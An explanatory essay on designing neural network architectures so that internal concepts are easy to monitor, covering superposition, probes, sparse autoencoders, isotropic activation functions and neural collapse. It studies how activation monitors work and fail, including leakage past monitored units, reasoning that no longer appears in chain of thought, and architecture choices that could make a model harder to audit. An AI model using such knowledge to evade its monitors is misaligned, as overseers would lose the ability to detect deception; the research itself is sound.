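# Should neural network architectures be chosen so that their internal concepts are easy to monitor?

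## What an internal code is and how a monitor reads it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the program does its task well. Engineers choose the network's architecture, meaning the kinds of parts it has and how they connect, but not what those parts come to represent. Users therefore learn little from an acceptable answer about whether the network has also represented something they would want to know about, such as a plan to deceive them. Some researchers want engineers to prefer architectures whose internal concepts are easy to monitor. Others reply that such architectures lose too much capability, or that people can read ordinary networks well enough after training. The question is whether ease of monitoring should influence the choice of architecture, and how much performance engineers should give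 up for it.

A simpler way to monitor a language model is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This method may be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to build monitors that inspect the inside of the model directly.

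### Activations and concepts

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units, also called neurons. For a given input, each unit produces a number, its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A layer of two units gives a point on a plane, while a layer in a large language model has thousands of dimensions. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the results. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

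The network's internal code is the way these vectors represent what it has taken in or computed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts. "The colour red" qualifies, and so might something people have no word for. A monitor that works from a list of named concepts would miss the unnamed ones.

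Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The activation vector h is then roughly a sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a concept's direction and each α is that concept's strength for the current input. In a classic example discussed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), subtracting the vector for the word "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Directions are convenient for both the network's next layer and a monitor because either can pick one out with a single weighted sum. But the assumption has known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

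### Discrete and smooth codes

In a discrete code, activation vectors fall into separate clusters or along a fixed set of directions. In a smooth code, the vector moves gradually as the meaning changes. Ordinary language models contain smooth codes for many graded quantities. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) fed Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, an age, a colour or a day of the week. The activations at layer 19 lay along smooth curves and surfaces, where neighbouring points had similar meanings. When the researchers gradually pushed the activations from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the curve affects the model's behaviour. *How to track your tangent space* (2026)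 cites work by Wurgaft and colleagues in which pushing activations off such a curve could destroy the model's fluency.

Suppose a concept has a true strength between 0 and 1, and a layer encodes it with two units. A discrete code sets the activations to (1,0) when the concept is absent and (0,1) when it is present, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each unit. A monitor can tell the two states apart by checking which unit is more active. Each noise-free point lies about 0.71 from the boundary where the activations are equal, which is seven times the standard deviation of the noise, so the monitor mistakes one state for the other less than once in a trillion readings. However, the code cannot represent intermediate strengths. If the true strength is 0.5, the network has to round it to 0 or 1, an error of 0.5 either way.

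More clusters reduce the rounding error. With k evenly spaced levels, the largest error is half the gap between neighbours, or 1/(2(k−1)), which is 0.25 for three levels, 0.125 for five and 0.05 for eleven. But if all the levels must lie on the line between (1,0) and (0,1), adding levels puts them closer together, and the monitor misreads them more often. It misreads a middle level about 0.04% of the time with three levels, about 8% with five and nearly half the time with eleven. The designer can restore the separation by giving each level its own unit, but eleven levels then need eleven units to represent a quantity that two could hold.

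A smooth code would place strength s at the point (1−s, s), so a strength of 0.5 would sit at (0.5, 0.5) without being rounded. The monitor can estimate s from the two activations with a typical error of 0.07, but it then needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A threshold of 0.3 will flag many harmless inputs, one of 0.8 will miss real cases, and an input whose true strength equals the threshold will set off the alarm half the time. With the discrete code, the monitor doesn't need a threshold, but only because the network has already applied one. If the network rounds a borderline case down to 0, the monitor reads 0 and cannot tell that the case was close.

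*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that a set of discrete features and a continuous curve can be equivalent descriptions of the same mechanism. However, splitting the curve into features gives an analyst more pieces to follow, which the paper calls "a kind of complexity tax".

### Superposition and units with several meanings

If every unit were monosemantic, meaning that it stood for one concept, a monitor could track a concept by reading the unit that stood for it. Many units in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than a layer has units by giving them overlapping directions.

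Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks, including one that had to pass five artificial features through a layer with only two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour, which is called interference. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out small false readings. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly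 perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

When a network has more directions than units, some units must take part in several directions. In a second experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each unit served one feature. When each feature was active one time in ten, a few units mixed features, and at one time in a thousand, all the units were highly polysemantic. A monitor that watched one of those units for deception would also react to the other features that unit represented.

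Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to large models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units to give each concept its own. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, revisited InceptionV1, an early image classifier that supplied much of the original evidence for polysemantic units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay offered as a working hypothesis, Cammarata blames flaws in the classifier's architecture. With ordinary improvements, and no change to model size or training data, 99–100% of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret. The disagreement matters because, if superposition is the main cause, clean units use up capacity that the network would otherwise fill, whereas if Cammarata is right, engineers have been getting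 cleaner units as a by-product of improving performance.

### Reading a network after training

The simplest tool for reading an existing network is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to predict whether a concept is present. A researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, records the activation vector h for each, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. In the two-unit example, the weights (−1, 1) with no offset give exactly the midway boundary. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run.

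A probe can find only concepts that someone thought to look for, because someone has to supply labelled examples. It may also detect a feature that merely accompanies the concept in the training examples. Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but doesn't show that the network uses it. One check is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the network may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy.

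Probes can also measure how widely a network spreads a concept. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) restrict the probe to the k units whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the concept. A single unit carries the concept nearly alone if the probe works well with k = 1, and the concept is spread across the layer if the probe needs dozens of units.

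A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation vector h as a few active entries from a long list of learned features and rebuilds the original vector from those entries. In the standard version, an encoder computes z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in), where z has several times as many entries as h, and a decoder produces a reconstruction ĥ from z. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in z, which pushes most entries to zero. After training, a person or another language model labels each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

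The labels can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with "s" which fails to fire on "short" because a separate feature for that word fires instead. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Sparse autoencoders also have trouble with smooth codes, because they assume that concepts are separate directions. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds on Llama 3.1 8B and found that all of them broke the curves into many local detectors with overlapping ranges. On the curve for years, some features responded to the final digit, firing once every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. The features described the quantity only as a group, so a monitor watching one of them would get only part of the information. Grouping the features afterwards by which ones fire together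 recovered some of the curves, though Bhalla and colleagues consider this a workaround.

### The dispute over designing readability in

These difficulties are much of the case for building readable networks from the start. A network with a few well-separated states has fewer states to label. Elhage and colleagues describe a larger benefit. In a network without superposition, listing the units would list the concepts, and a complete list would help support the claim that the network has no mechanism for deliberate deception, which a sample of good behaviour cannot do.

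Separate clusters also give a monitor clearer boundaries. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, notes that many current interpretability tools depend on this separation. Bird also warns that someone could choose activation functions that produce smoother codes to make a model harder to audit.

Finally, a readable network would need less help from a second model, whose errors can mislead the monitor. Barez and colleagues cite a test of cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but span all of a model's layers. When researchers substituted the transcoder's reconstructions throughout a small 18-layer model, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts, so an analyst studying the modified model would often be studying a system that behaves differently from the original.

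But suspicion, confidence and danger come in degrees, and a code that rounds them may discard information that the monitor or the network itself needs. In Bird's early results, clustering is associated with less accurate reconstruction of the input.

Lost capacity may be a bigger problem. Language models store facts about people whose names appear less than once in a million words or word fragments, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition lets a network hold so many rare concepts that it works like a much larger one. They expect that superposition could be removed, but that a network with the same number of units would then perform much worse. However, they note that computing power limits developers more than the number of units does, and a network that runs only some of its parts on each input can have more units for the same computation. The loss in performance could therefore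 be smaller than a comparison at equal unit counts suggests. Decoding a finished model doesn't reduce its performance, but they describe it as a massive engineering task involving matrices of millions of units by billions of text fragments.

The part of a network that a monitor can read may not be the part that drives its behaviour. Training rewards a network for doing its task, not for keeping information where a designer has labelled it. Information that travels by another route is called leakage. For example, researchers have found a single direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures in the same model may carry refusal too. A monitor on a labelled unit could then read zero while other units produced the behaviour.

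### Three meanings of "readable"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "readable", which people apply to clear labels, to traceable mechanisms and to successful monitoring.

A unit has a clear label if a short description predicts when it fires, but a clearly labelled unit is not necessarily a good detector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected single units in open-weight language models by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. Without further training, these units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

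A mechanism is traceable if an analyst can follow how parts of the network combine to produce a behaviour. Researchers call these connected parts a circuit. They test a circuit by disabling it, which should damage the behaviour, and by disabling the rest of the network, which should leave the behaviour intact. Few small circuits pass both tests cleanly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. The unexplained remainder matters for safety because it may contain the unusual cases.

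A monitor succeeds if it catches bad behaviour in use without too many false alarms. It doesn't have to explain the mechanism, and simple probes have caught behaviours that researchers planted in models without doing so. Two large interpretability teams have moved towards this practical standard. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Anthropic's team, according to Lindsey, used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work and now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. By this standard, a new architecture with tidy units still has to support better detection than a trained probe on an ordinary network.

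## Two activation functions in small autoencoders: clustered and continuous codes

The activation function is one of the easiest parts of a network to change, often by editing one line. If it influences whether the internal code is discrete or smooth, engineers already have a simple way to choose between them. Bird, a doctoral researcher at the University of Manchester, tested this in very small networks by changing only the activation function. Activations gathered in narrow clusters with the ordinary kind of function but spread out much more evenly with the alternative, and the network usually did its task better with the alternative. The experiments provide evidence about the form of the code but only indirect evidence about how well anyone could read it, because Bird did not test a monitor on either kind.

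The networks were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a layer too narrow to hold a copy. Most of Bird's autoencoders used CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which the network compressed to 18 (24 or 32 in some versions) and then expanded back to 3,072. Training reduced the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt numbers.

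Bird avoided classifiers because their output layer, with one unit per category, could produce clusters by itself. An autoencoder has no categories, and it must preserve fine distinctions between images to reconstruct them, which clustering would blur. Clusters in an autoencoder are therefore more likely to come from the network's design than from the task.

### Two versions of tanh

The function tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It barely changes small numbers, turns 1 into 0.76 and turns 3 into 0.995. Networks normally apply it to each unit separately, so that f(x) = (tanh x₁, tanh x₂, …). Bird's alternative applies it to the length of the whole vector and keeps the vector's direction:

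f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

In a layer of two units, the inputs (1, 1) and (1.414, 0) both have length 1.414, but the first lies on the diagonal between the units' axes and the second lies on the first unit's axis. The unit-by-unit function turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76), which has length 1.08, and (1.414, 0) into (0.89, 0), which has length 0.89. The length-based function turns them into (0.63, 0.63) and (0.89, 0), both of length 0.89.

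The difference grows with more units. In an 18-unit layer, the unit-by-unit function shrinks an input of length 4.24 to 3.23 if the input is spread equally over all the units, and to 1.00 if it lies on one axis. The function also changes the direction of most vectors. For example, it turns (2, 1) from 27 degrees away from the first axis to 38 degrees away.

Bird calls a function anisotropic if its effect depends on direction, and isotropic if it doesn't. Formally, an isotropic function satisfies f(Rx) = R f(x) for every rotation or reflection R, so rotating a vector before applying the function gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. Unit-by-unit tanh fails this test. Rotating (1.414, 0) by 45 degrees gives (1, 1), and then applying tanh gives a vector of length 1.08. Applying tanh first and then rotating gives a vector of length 0.89. Unit-by-unit tanh passes only for operations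 that swap units or reverse their signs, so it singles out the units' axes. The two activation functions agree exactly on those axes, which makes them a well-matched pair for an experiment.

### How a function can gather activations

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error. To compute each step, the training algorithm sends a correction backwards through the network, and each activation function multiplies the correction by its own slope.

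With the unit-by-unit function, the same correction moves an activation vector by different amounts depending on where the vector lies relative to the axes. At (1.414, 0), the function passes back all of a sideways push, towards the second unit's axis, but only 0.21 of a push along the vector's own direction. At (1, 1), it passes back 0.42 of either push. The length-based function passes back 0.63 of a sideways push and 0.21 of a lengthwise one at both points, and at every other point the same distance from the origin.

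Bird writes this as an equation. If x is the vector arriving from the previous layer and z is the vector the layer feeds into its activation function, one training step changes z to approximately

z − η(‖x‖² + 1) Jᵀg

where g is the correction arriving from later layers, η is the step size and J is the table of slopes. Only J depends directly on the choice of activation function. For unit-by-unit tanh, J scales each unit's correction by its own factor, 1 − tanh²(zᵢ). For the length-based version, it scales sideways corrections by tanh(r)/r and lengthwise ones by 1 − tanh²(r), where r is the length of z.

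Bird argues that over many steps, the uneven scaling can make activations collect in some regions and thin out in others. Because the unevenness repeats around every axis, the clusters should repeat in the same pattern. However, the equation covers only one layer, one input and one step, and Bird does not derive from it where the clusters will settle. The argument makes clusters plausible, but experiments are needed to show that they form.

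Bird (2025) had already found, in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, that activations tend to line up with the directions an activation function singles out, even when those directions are not the units' own axes. The autoencoder experiments added a comparison which that study lacked, with a function that singles out no directions.

### Clusters with and without preferred directions

Bird trained five networks with each function for 125 passes through the training images. Many of the measurements come from the first narrow layer, which sits before any activation function. Tanh limits each output to between −1 and 1, so activations measured after it might cluster near those limits. Activations in the first narrow layer have no such limits, so any pattern there must have developed through training.

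To visualize the 18-dimensional space, Bird plotted a plane for each of the 153 pairs of units. Bird kept only the activation vectors that had more than 75% of their length in a given plane, then overlaid all the planes. In the combined picture, clusters on the units' axes appear as bright horizontal and vertical rays, and a smooth code appears as a cloud or a ring.

The networks with unit-by-unit tanh developed narrow rays, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them, and the rays sharpened during training. The networks with length-based tanh produced rounder clouds without a consistent direction. The number of points passing the 75% test stayed near 2,000 in the length-based networks but rose from near 2,000 to about 200,000 in the unit-by-unit networks.

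CIFAR contains only 60,000 images, so the 200,000 points must include repeats, and this rise doesn't establish Bird's conclusion that the great majority of activations had joined the rays. A vector on one unit's axis passes the test in all 17 planes that contain that axis, so the points could come from as few as 12,000 images. The hundredfold rise in points could therefore reflect only a sixfold rise in the number of images that pass. That would still be a large change, and the length-based networks showed nothing like it.

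Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky-ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. The ordinary version again produced narrow rays, and a length-based version did not. Leaky-ReLU never flattens out as tanh does, so flattening cannot be the general cause of the clusters. The first-layer rays usually ran along a single diagonal, on which the units are either all positive or all negative. Leaky-ReLU leaves a vector unchanged only when every unit is positive, which is one of 262,144 possible sign patterns for 18 units. Bird suggests that the rays follow the diagonal because training seems to draw activations towards the edge of that region.

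When Bird altered Leaky-ReLU to treat positive and negative numbers alike, as tanh does, many of the rays moved to the units' axes. The function's symmetry therefore seems to predict the pattern better than its exact formula does, and an engineer might be able to influence where clusters form as well as whether they form. But the options are limited, since another variant, which Bird built with a third kind of symmetry, failed to train.

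The contrast also appeared on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, though Bird had to brighten one of the plots to make the rays visible. Wider layers gave sharper rays. In layers of only 12 units, some networks with unit-by-unit tanh had activations that lay away from the axes, perhaps because such small layers had to represent information with combinations of units.

Some deeper networks with unit-by-unit tanh produced emptier pictures than the length-based networks did. Bird attributes this to clusters that the method cannot detect. A vector spread equally over 18 units has only a third of its length in any one plane, so it always fails the 75% test. This explanation may be right, but a picture with hidden clusters looks the same as one with none. More generally, the evidence for clustering depends on judging pictures by eye, and Bird leaves a suitable statistical measure to later work.

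A monitor would need usable labels for the clusters, but the autoencoder study also did not check whether each ray corresponds to a recognisable concept. At least some clusters probably have such labels, because Bird had earlier found "grandmother neurons", units that stand for one recognisable thing, in a variety of networks.

### Reconstruction error

The two functions also differed in how well the networks rebuilt their images. In some runs Bird normalised the images, rescaling each of the 3,072 numbers to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the dataset. Without this step all the inputs are positive, and the data themselves are biased towards some directions.

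On normalised CIFAR images, length-based tanh had the lower error at every width and depth, with little variation between repeats. Results on unnormalised images were mixed. The two functions often had similar errors, and in one network with 32 units per layer, unit-by-unit tanh on unnormalised images had the lowest error of all four combinations. On normalised MNIST digits, the length-based function had the lower error in every case but one, where its error was slightly higher. Length-based Leaky-ReLU had a much lower error than the ordinary version in all the CIFAR comparisons.

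These results are weaker evidence about clustering than about the functions themselves. The length-based function preserves the direction of every input vector, which could help reconstruction whether or not activations cluster. Bird also used one learning rate throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how each function performs at its best learning rate. On the other hand, the length-based functions were placeholders that nobody had tried to optimise, whereas researchers have refined unit-by-unit functions for decades. Bird calls the results preliminary.

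If clustering does cause the higher error, developers who keep the ordinary activation function, which produces clusters, would forgo a possible improvement. People debating readable architectures usually assume instead that developers would have to give up performance they already have. Here, developers would have a performance reason to switch to smoother codes, and they might do so without considering what a monitor would lose.

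### Bird's conjectures about continuous codes

In the position paper *Isotropic Deep Learning* (2025), Bird argues that standard activation functions introduce unintended biases that no task requires. Bird proposes isotropic functions as a possible default, provided that researchers can develop a good range of them. The argument depends partly on three conjectures that the autoencoder experiments do not test.

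Continuous codes may help with interpolation, the use of points between known examples. Many properties of the world vary continuously, including lighting, shape and facial expression. If the internal code is continuous too, a point halfway between two activations may represent something halfway between two images. Bird expects this to help networks that generate images or other data. In the experiments, activations filled the space more evenly, but Bird did not decode points between them to check whether the results made sense.

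Bird also conjectures that continuous codes can hold more than discrete ones. Clusters at both ends of every axis give 2n directions for n units, which is 36 for 18 units and 64 for 32, while the volume available to a continuous code grows exponentially with n. The pictures fit this idea, because activations in the length-based networks thinned out as the layers grew wider, as though filling a larger space. But extra volume is useful only if later layers can tell neighbouring points apart, and Bird did not measure how much information either code carried. A discrete code can also use more than 2n directions, because superposition allows many overlapping ones, as Bird acknowledges.

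Bird's third conjecture is that clustered networks could be less robust to attacks. Clusters leave gaps between them, and few activations fall in these gaps during training. A small disturbance to the input might push an activation into a gap and produce an unpredictable output. Bird reports no attacks on either kind of network.

### Classifiers and larger networks

Bird expects clustering to do less harm in classification, where the network has to discard differences within a category anyway, although clustering might merge some inputs too early. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) provides a partial check. Bird trained plain image classifiers with each version of tanh on six datasets, using two to five hidden layers of 500 or 1,000 units. The table gives the percentage of test images that networks with each function classified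 correctly, first for that function's best of the eight architectures and then for the largest.

| Dataset | Unit-by-unit, best | Length-based, best | Unit-by-unit, largest | Length-based, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.2 | 95.4 | 96.6 | 95.2 |
| EMNIST (letters A–J) | 93.3 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 89.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 87.8 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2 | 46.0 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
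| CIFAR-100 | 18.7 | 19.6 | 12.3 | 17.0 |
| Caltech-256 | 14.2 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 12.4 |

On each of the last three datasets in the table, which are the hardest, the length-based function was more accurate in seven of the eight architectures. Bird finds this encouraging for larger networks, but much of the advantage arises because unit-by-unit tanh gets worse as these networks grow. When each function is used with its best architecture, unit-by-unit tanh is more accurate on four of the six datasets, including Caltech-256. Accuracy on the harder datasets is also low, because these networks lack the features that make modern image classifiers effective. Bird did not report whether activations in these classifiers formed clusters, so the results compare only the functions themselves.

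Even in the small autoencoders, the activation function does not fully determine the form of the code. When Bird made the length-based networks deeper, some of them developed clusters too. These clusters mostly did not line up with the units' axes, and the distribution became smoother again in later layers. Bird concludes that the clusters were useful for the task, and that an isotropic function permits clustering without encouraging it. If so, a network might form separate states for the concepts that need them and keep the rest continuous. Anyone monitoring the network would then have to find those states without knowing their directions in advance.

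These results are harder to extend to language models. Bird considers transformers the hardest architecture to make predictions about, because they combine many operations that may each favour different directions. Normalisation, the starting weights, the training algorithm and the output layer can all single out particular units. Bird removed these influences from the autoencoders as far as possible to isolate the activation function, but changing only a transformer's activation function would leave them in place.

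An activation function applied unit by unit doesn't guarantee a discrete code in a large model. Llama 3.1 8B uses one, and Bhalla and colleagues still found smooth curves for temperatures, ages and dates in its activations. They found these curves in the residual stream, which Bird's networks did not have. Bird's result may hold in some parts of a transformer but not others, and the autoencoder experiments don't establish which parts.

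### Monitoring a continuous code

A smooth code is harder to sort into labelled states, but there may be other ways to monitor it. Bird proposes two, which both rely on an isotropic function giving the same result whether a rotation comes before or after it.

In an ordinary layer, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Singular value decomposition rewrites the layer's weight matrix W as RΛQᵀ, where Qᵀ rotates or reflects the input, Λ stretches or shrinks the result along each axis, and R rotates or reflects it again. If the activation functions on both sides are isotropic, an engineer can move R and Qᵀ past them and merge them into the weights of the neighbouring layers. Only Λ remains, so each unit connects to a single unit in the next layer, and the engineer can rank the connections by strength.

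This is called diagonalising the layer, and in principle it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. When Bird diagonalised a classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, the outputs changed by less than 0.001%, which is consistent with rounding error. Diagonalising would change the behaviour of a network with unit-by-unit tanh, which fails the rotation test.

Diagonalising makes the connections between layers easier to trace, but it doesn't reveal what any unit represents. The new axes reflect how strongly the weights stretch each direction, and a direction they stretch strongly may still mix several concepts. For monitoring, Bird therefore suggests choosing the rotation by independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals. The method finds directions along which the activations vary as independently as possible. An engineer could then rotate the network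 so that each unit carries one component, work out what each component means, and watch the units while the network runs.

None of the six experiments in the 2026 paper tests this proposal. Its success would depend on whether independent components match the concepts a monitor needs, and Bird notes that the method can resolve only some concepts. The method is also designed to find separate directions, so it might split curved concepts, as sparse autoencoders do.

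The readable version would have drawbacks too. Diagonalising alternate layers let Bird remove between 4% and 37% of a network's weights with almost no effect on its accuracy. The rotation that separates concepts will generally differ from the one that lets weights be removed, so the engineer has to choose between them for a given layer. Independent component analysis also requires a particular kind of normalisation after the activation function, and keeping the network's outputs exact then takes extra computation.

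Both procedures are harder to apply to a transformer. Many layers read from and write to the residual stream, so rotating it would require adjusting all of them at once. Bird sketches mathematically how diagonalising could work inside the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, but reports no experiment.

A monitor that uses linear probes may not need Bird's clusters. Rotating the activations and the probe's weights together leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so a probe can find a concept equally well whether or not the concept lines up with a unit. The clusters would mainly help a monitor that reads single units or assigns activations to labelled groups. Bird's experiments do not test whether the clusters would also make a trained probe more accurate.

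## Image classifiers: tight clusters, unfamiliar inputs and transfer

Image classifiers offer more direct evidence than Bird's autoencoders on whether clusters help a monitor. Researchers have varied how tightly a classifier's activations cluster and measured the effect on a monitoring task and on a capability. The monitoring task is to notice unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph of a flower shown to a network that has learned only animals and furniture. The capability is transfer, which means applying what a network has learned to a new task. Tighter clusters usually went with better detection and worse transfer, though other differences between the networks explain part of the result.

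### Neural collapse

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) examines classifiers that continue training after they already label every training image correctly. In the last layer before the output, the activations for each class shrink towards their average, and the class averages spread out as evenly as possible. Measured from the overall average, the averages of three classes end up 120 degrees apart, and those of a hundred classes about 90.6 degrees apart. This process, called neural collapse, ends in a discrete code with one cluster per class. Unlike in Bird's autoencoders, the training labels supply a name for every cluster. Complete collapse takes prolonged training, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the trend appears earlier, across many architectures.

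The usual measure of collapse, NC1, compares variation within classes to variation between them:

NC1 = (1/C) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how activations vary around their class average, Σ_B describes how the class averages vary around the overall average, and † marks a kind of matrix inverse. Lower values mean tighter clusters.

With a single unit, NC1 is the variance within classes divided by the variance between classes, then divided by C. Suppose the unit's activations are 2 and 4 for two photographs of cats, and 8 and 10 for two photographs of dogs. The class averages are 3 and 9, and the overall average is 6. Each activation is 1 away from its class average, so the variance within classes is 1. Each class average is 3 away from the overall average, so the variance between classes is 9. NC1 is then ½ × 1/9, or about 0.056. If further training moves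 the activations to 2.9 and 3.1 for the cats and 8.9 and 9.1 for the dogs, NC1 falls to about 0.00056.

### Empty space and lost detail

Now suppose a photograph of a teapot produces an activation of 4.5. Before the extra training, this is 1.5 standard deviations from the average for cats, so the teapot could pass for a slightly unusual cat. Afterwards, it is 15 standard deviations away, in a region where no cats or dogs fall, so a monitor can easily flag it.

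This argument assumes that the teapot lands in the gap, but the network could instead map it onto the cats. Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar inputs tend to land away from the known classes. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which collapse pushed unfamiliar inputs towards right angles with the class averages. Such an input resembles no class, so the network's outputs for it are all weak.

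The same shrinkage can harm transfer. Suppose the cat at 2 was pale and the cat at 4 was dark. A probe for coat colour could separate them with a threshold at 3. After the extra training, the two cats are only 0.2 apart. After complete collapse they are identical, so no probe on that layer could recover their colour. Training to tell cats from dogs does not penalise the network for losing this difference.

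### Measuring detection and transfer together

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) measured both effects in the same networks. They trained three convolutional networks (VGG17, ResNet18 and ResNet34) and two image transformers (ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small) on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training photographs in 100 categories. The unfamiliar images came from eight other datasets and included flowers, birds, aircraft, pets and artistic renderings of objects.

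Each network consisted of a large encoder, followed by a two-layer projector and a classifier. Harun and colleagues added a penalty to keep the encoder's activations spread out. They scaled all activation vectors to the same length, measured the distance d from each vector to its nearest neighbour, and used the average of −log d as the penalty, which grows without limit as any of these distances approaches zero. To make the projector collapse, they froze its weights in an evenly spaced pattern like the one that class averages approach, and scaled its output vectors to length 1.

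For detection, they scored each image by log Σ exp(fₖ), where fₖ is the network's output for class k. The score is high when at least one class has a strong output. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. For transfer, they trained a small new classifier on the activations to sort the images in each unfamiliar dataset into that dataset's categories. The table gives averages over the eight datasets.

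| Network | NC1, encoder | NC1, projector | Unfamiliar images missed, encoder (%) | Unfamiliar images missed, projector (%) | Transfer error, encoder (%) | Transfer error, projector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 | 0.39 | 87.6 | 65.1 | 41.9 | 66.4 |
| ResNet18 | 1.76 | 0.34 | 86.2 | 69.7 | 47.7 | 63.1 |
| ResNet34 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 85.1 | 70.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 | 2.75 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
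| ViT-Small | 1.61 | 0.82 | 91.4 | 82.1 | 51.1 | 62.6 |

In every network, the collapsed projector was better than the spread-out encoder at detecting unfamiliar images, but worse at transfer. Using the projector for detection and the encoder for transfer also beat ordinary versions of the three networks that Harun and colleagues compared. With VGG17, the share of unfamiliar images missed fell from 94.9% to 65.1% and transfer error fell from 49.5% to 41.9%. The transfer gain was only 1.7 percentage points for ResNet18 and negligible for ViT-Tiny. Error on the original 100 categories rose by less than one percentage point in all three.

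The detectors were still poor. The ordinary VGG17 did no better than a monitor that flagged 5% of all images at random, which would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The improved version still missed about two in three. Results also depended heavily on the kind of image, with VGG17's projector missing 42% of the flowers but 99% of the aircraft.

Spreading out activations can also reduce accuracy on the original task. In a smaller experiment with ten categories and no projector, Harun and colleagues raised the weight of the spreading penalty from 0 to 1. Average transfer error fell from 77.8% to 65.0%, while error on the original ten categories rose from 9.2% to 12.8%.

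### How much collapse explains

Across the layers of VGG17, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. But later layers differ from earlier ones in more than their degree of collapse, and some direct comparisons don't fit the pattern. A one-layer projector was about as collapsed as the two-layer version, with an NC1 of 0.38, but it missed 87.4% of unfamiliar images instead of 65.1%. Freezing the classifier as well gave the tightest clusters, with an NC1 of 0.09, but slightly worse detection. In ViT-Tiny, detection was better than in the ordinary network even though the clusters were looser.

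Much of the transfer gain may have come from another change, to how the network rescales activations. Networks usually do this using statistics from a whole batch of images, but Harun and colleagues used a method that treats each image separately. In VGG17, this lowered transfer error by 10.1 points, compared with 2.7 for the spreading penalty. The new method reduced collapse in the encoder, but it could also have helped in other ways.

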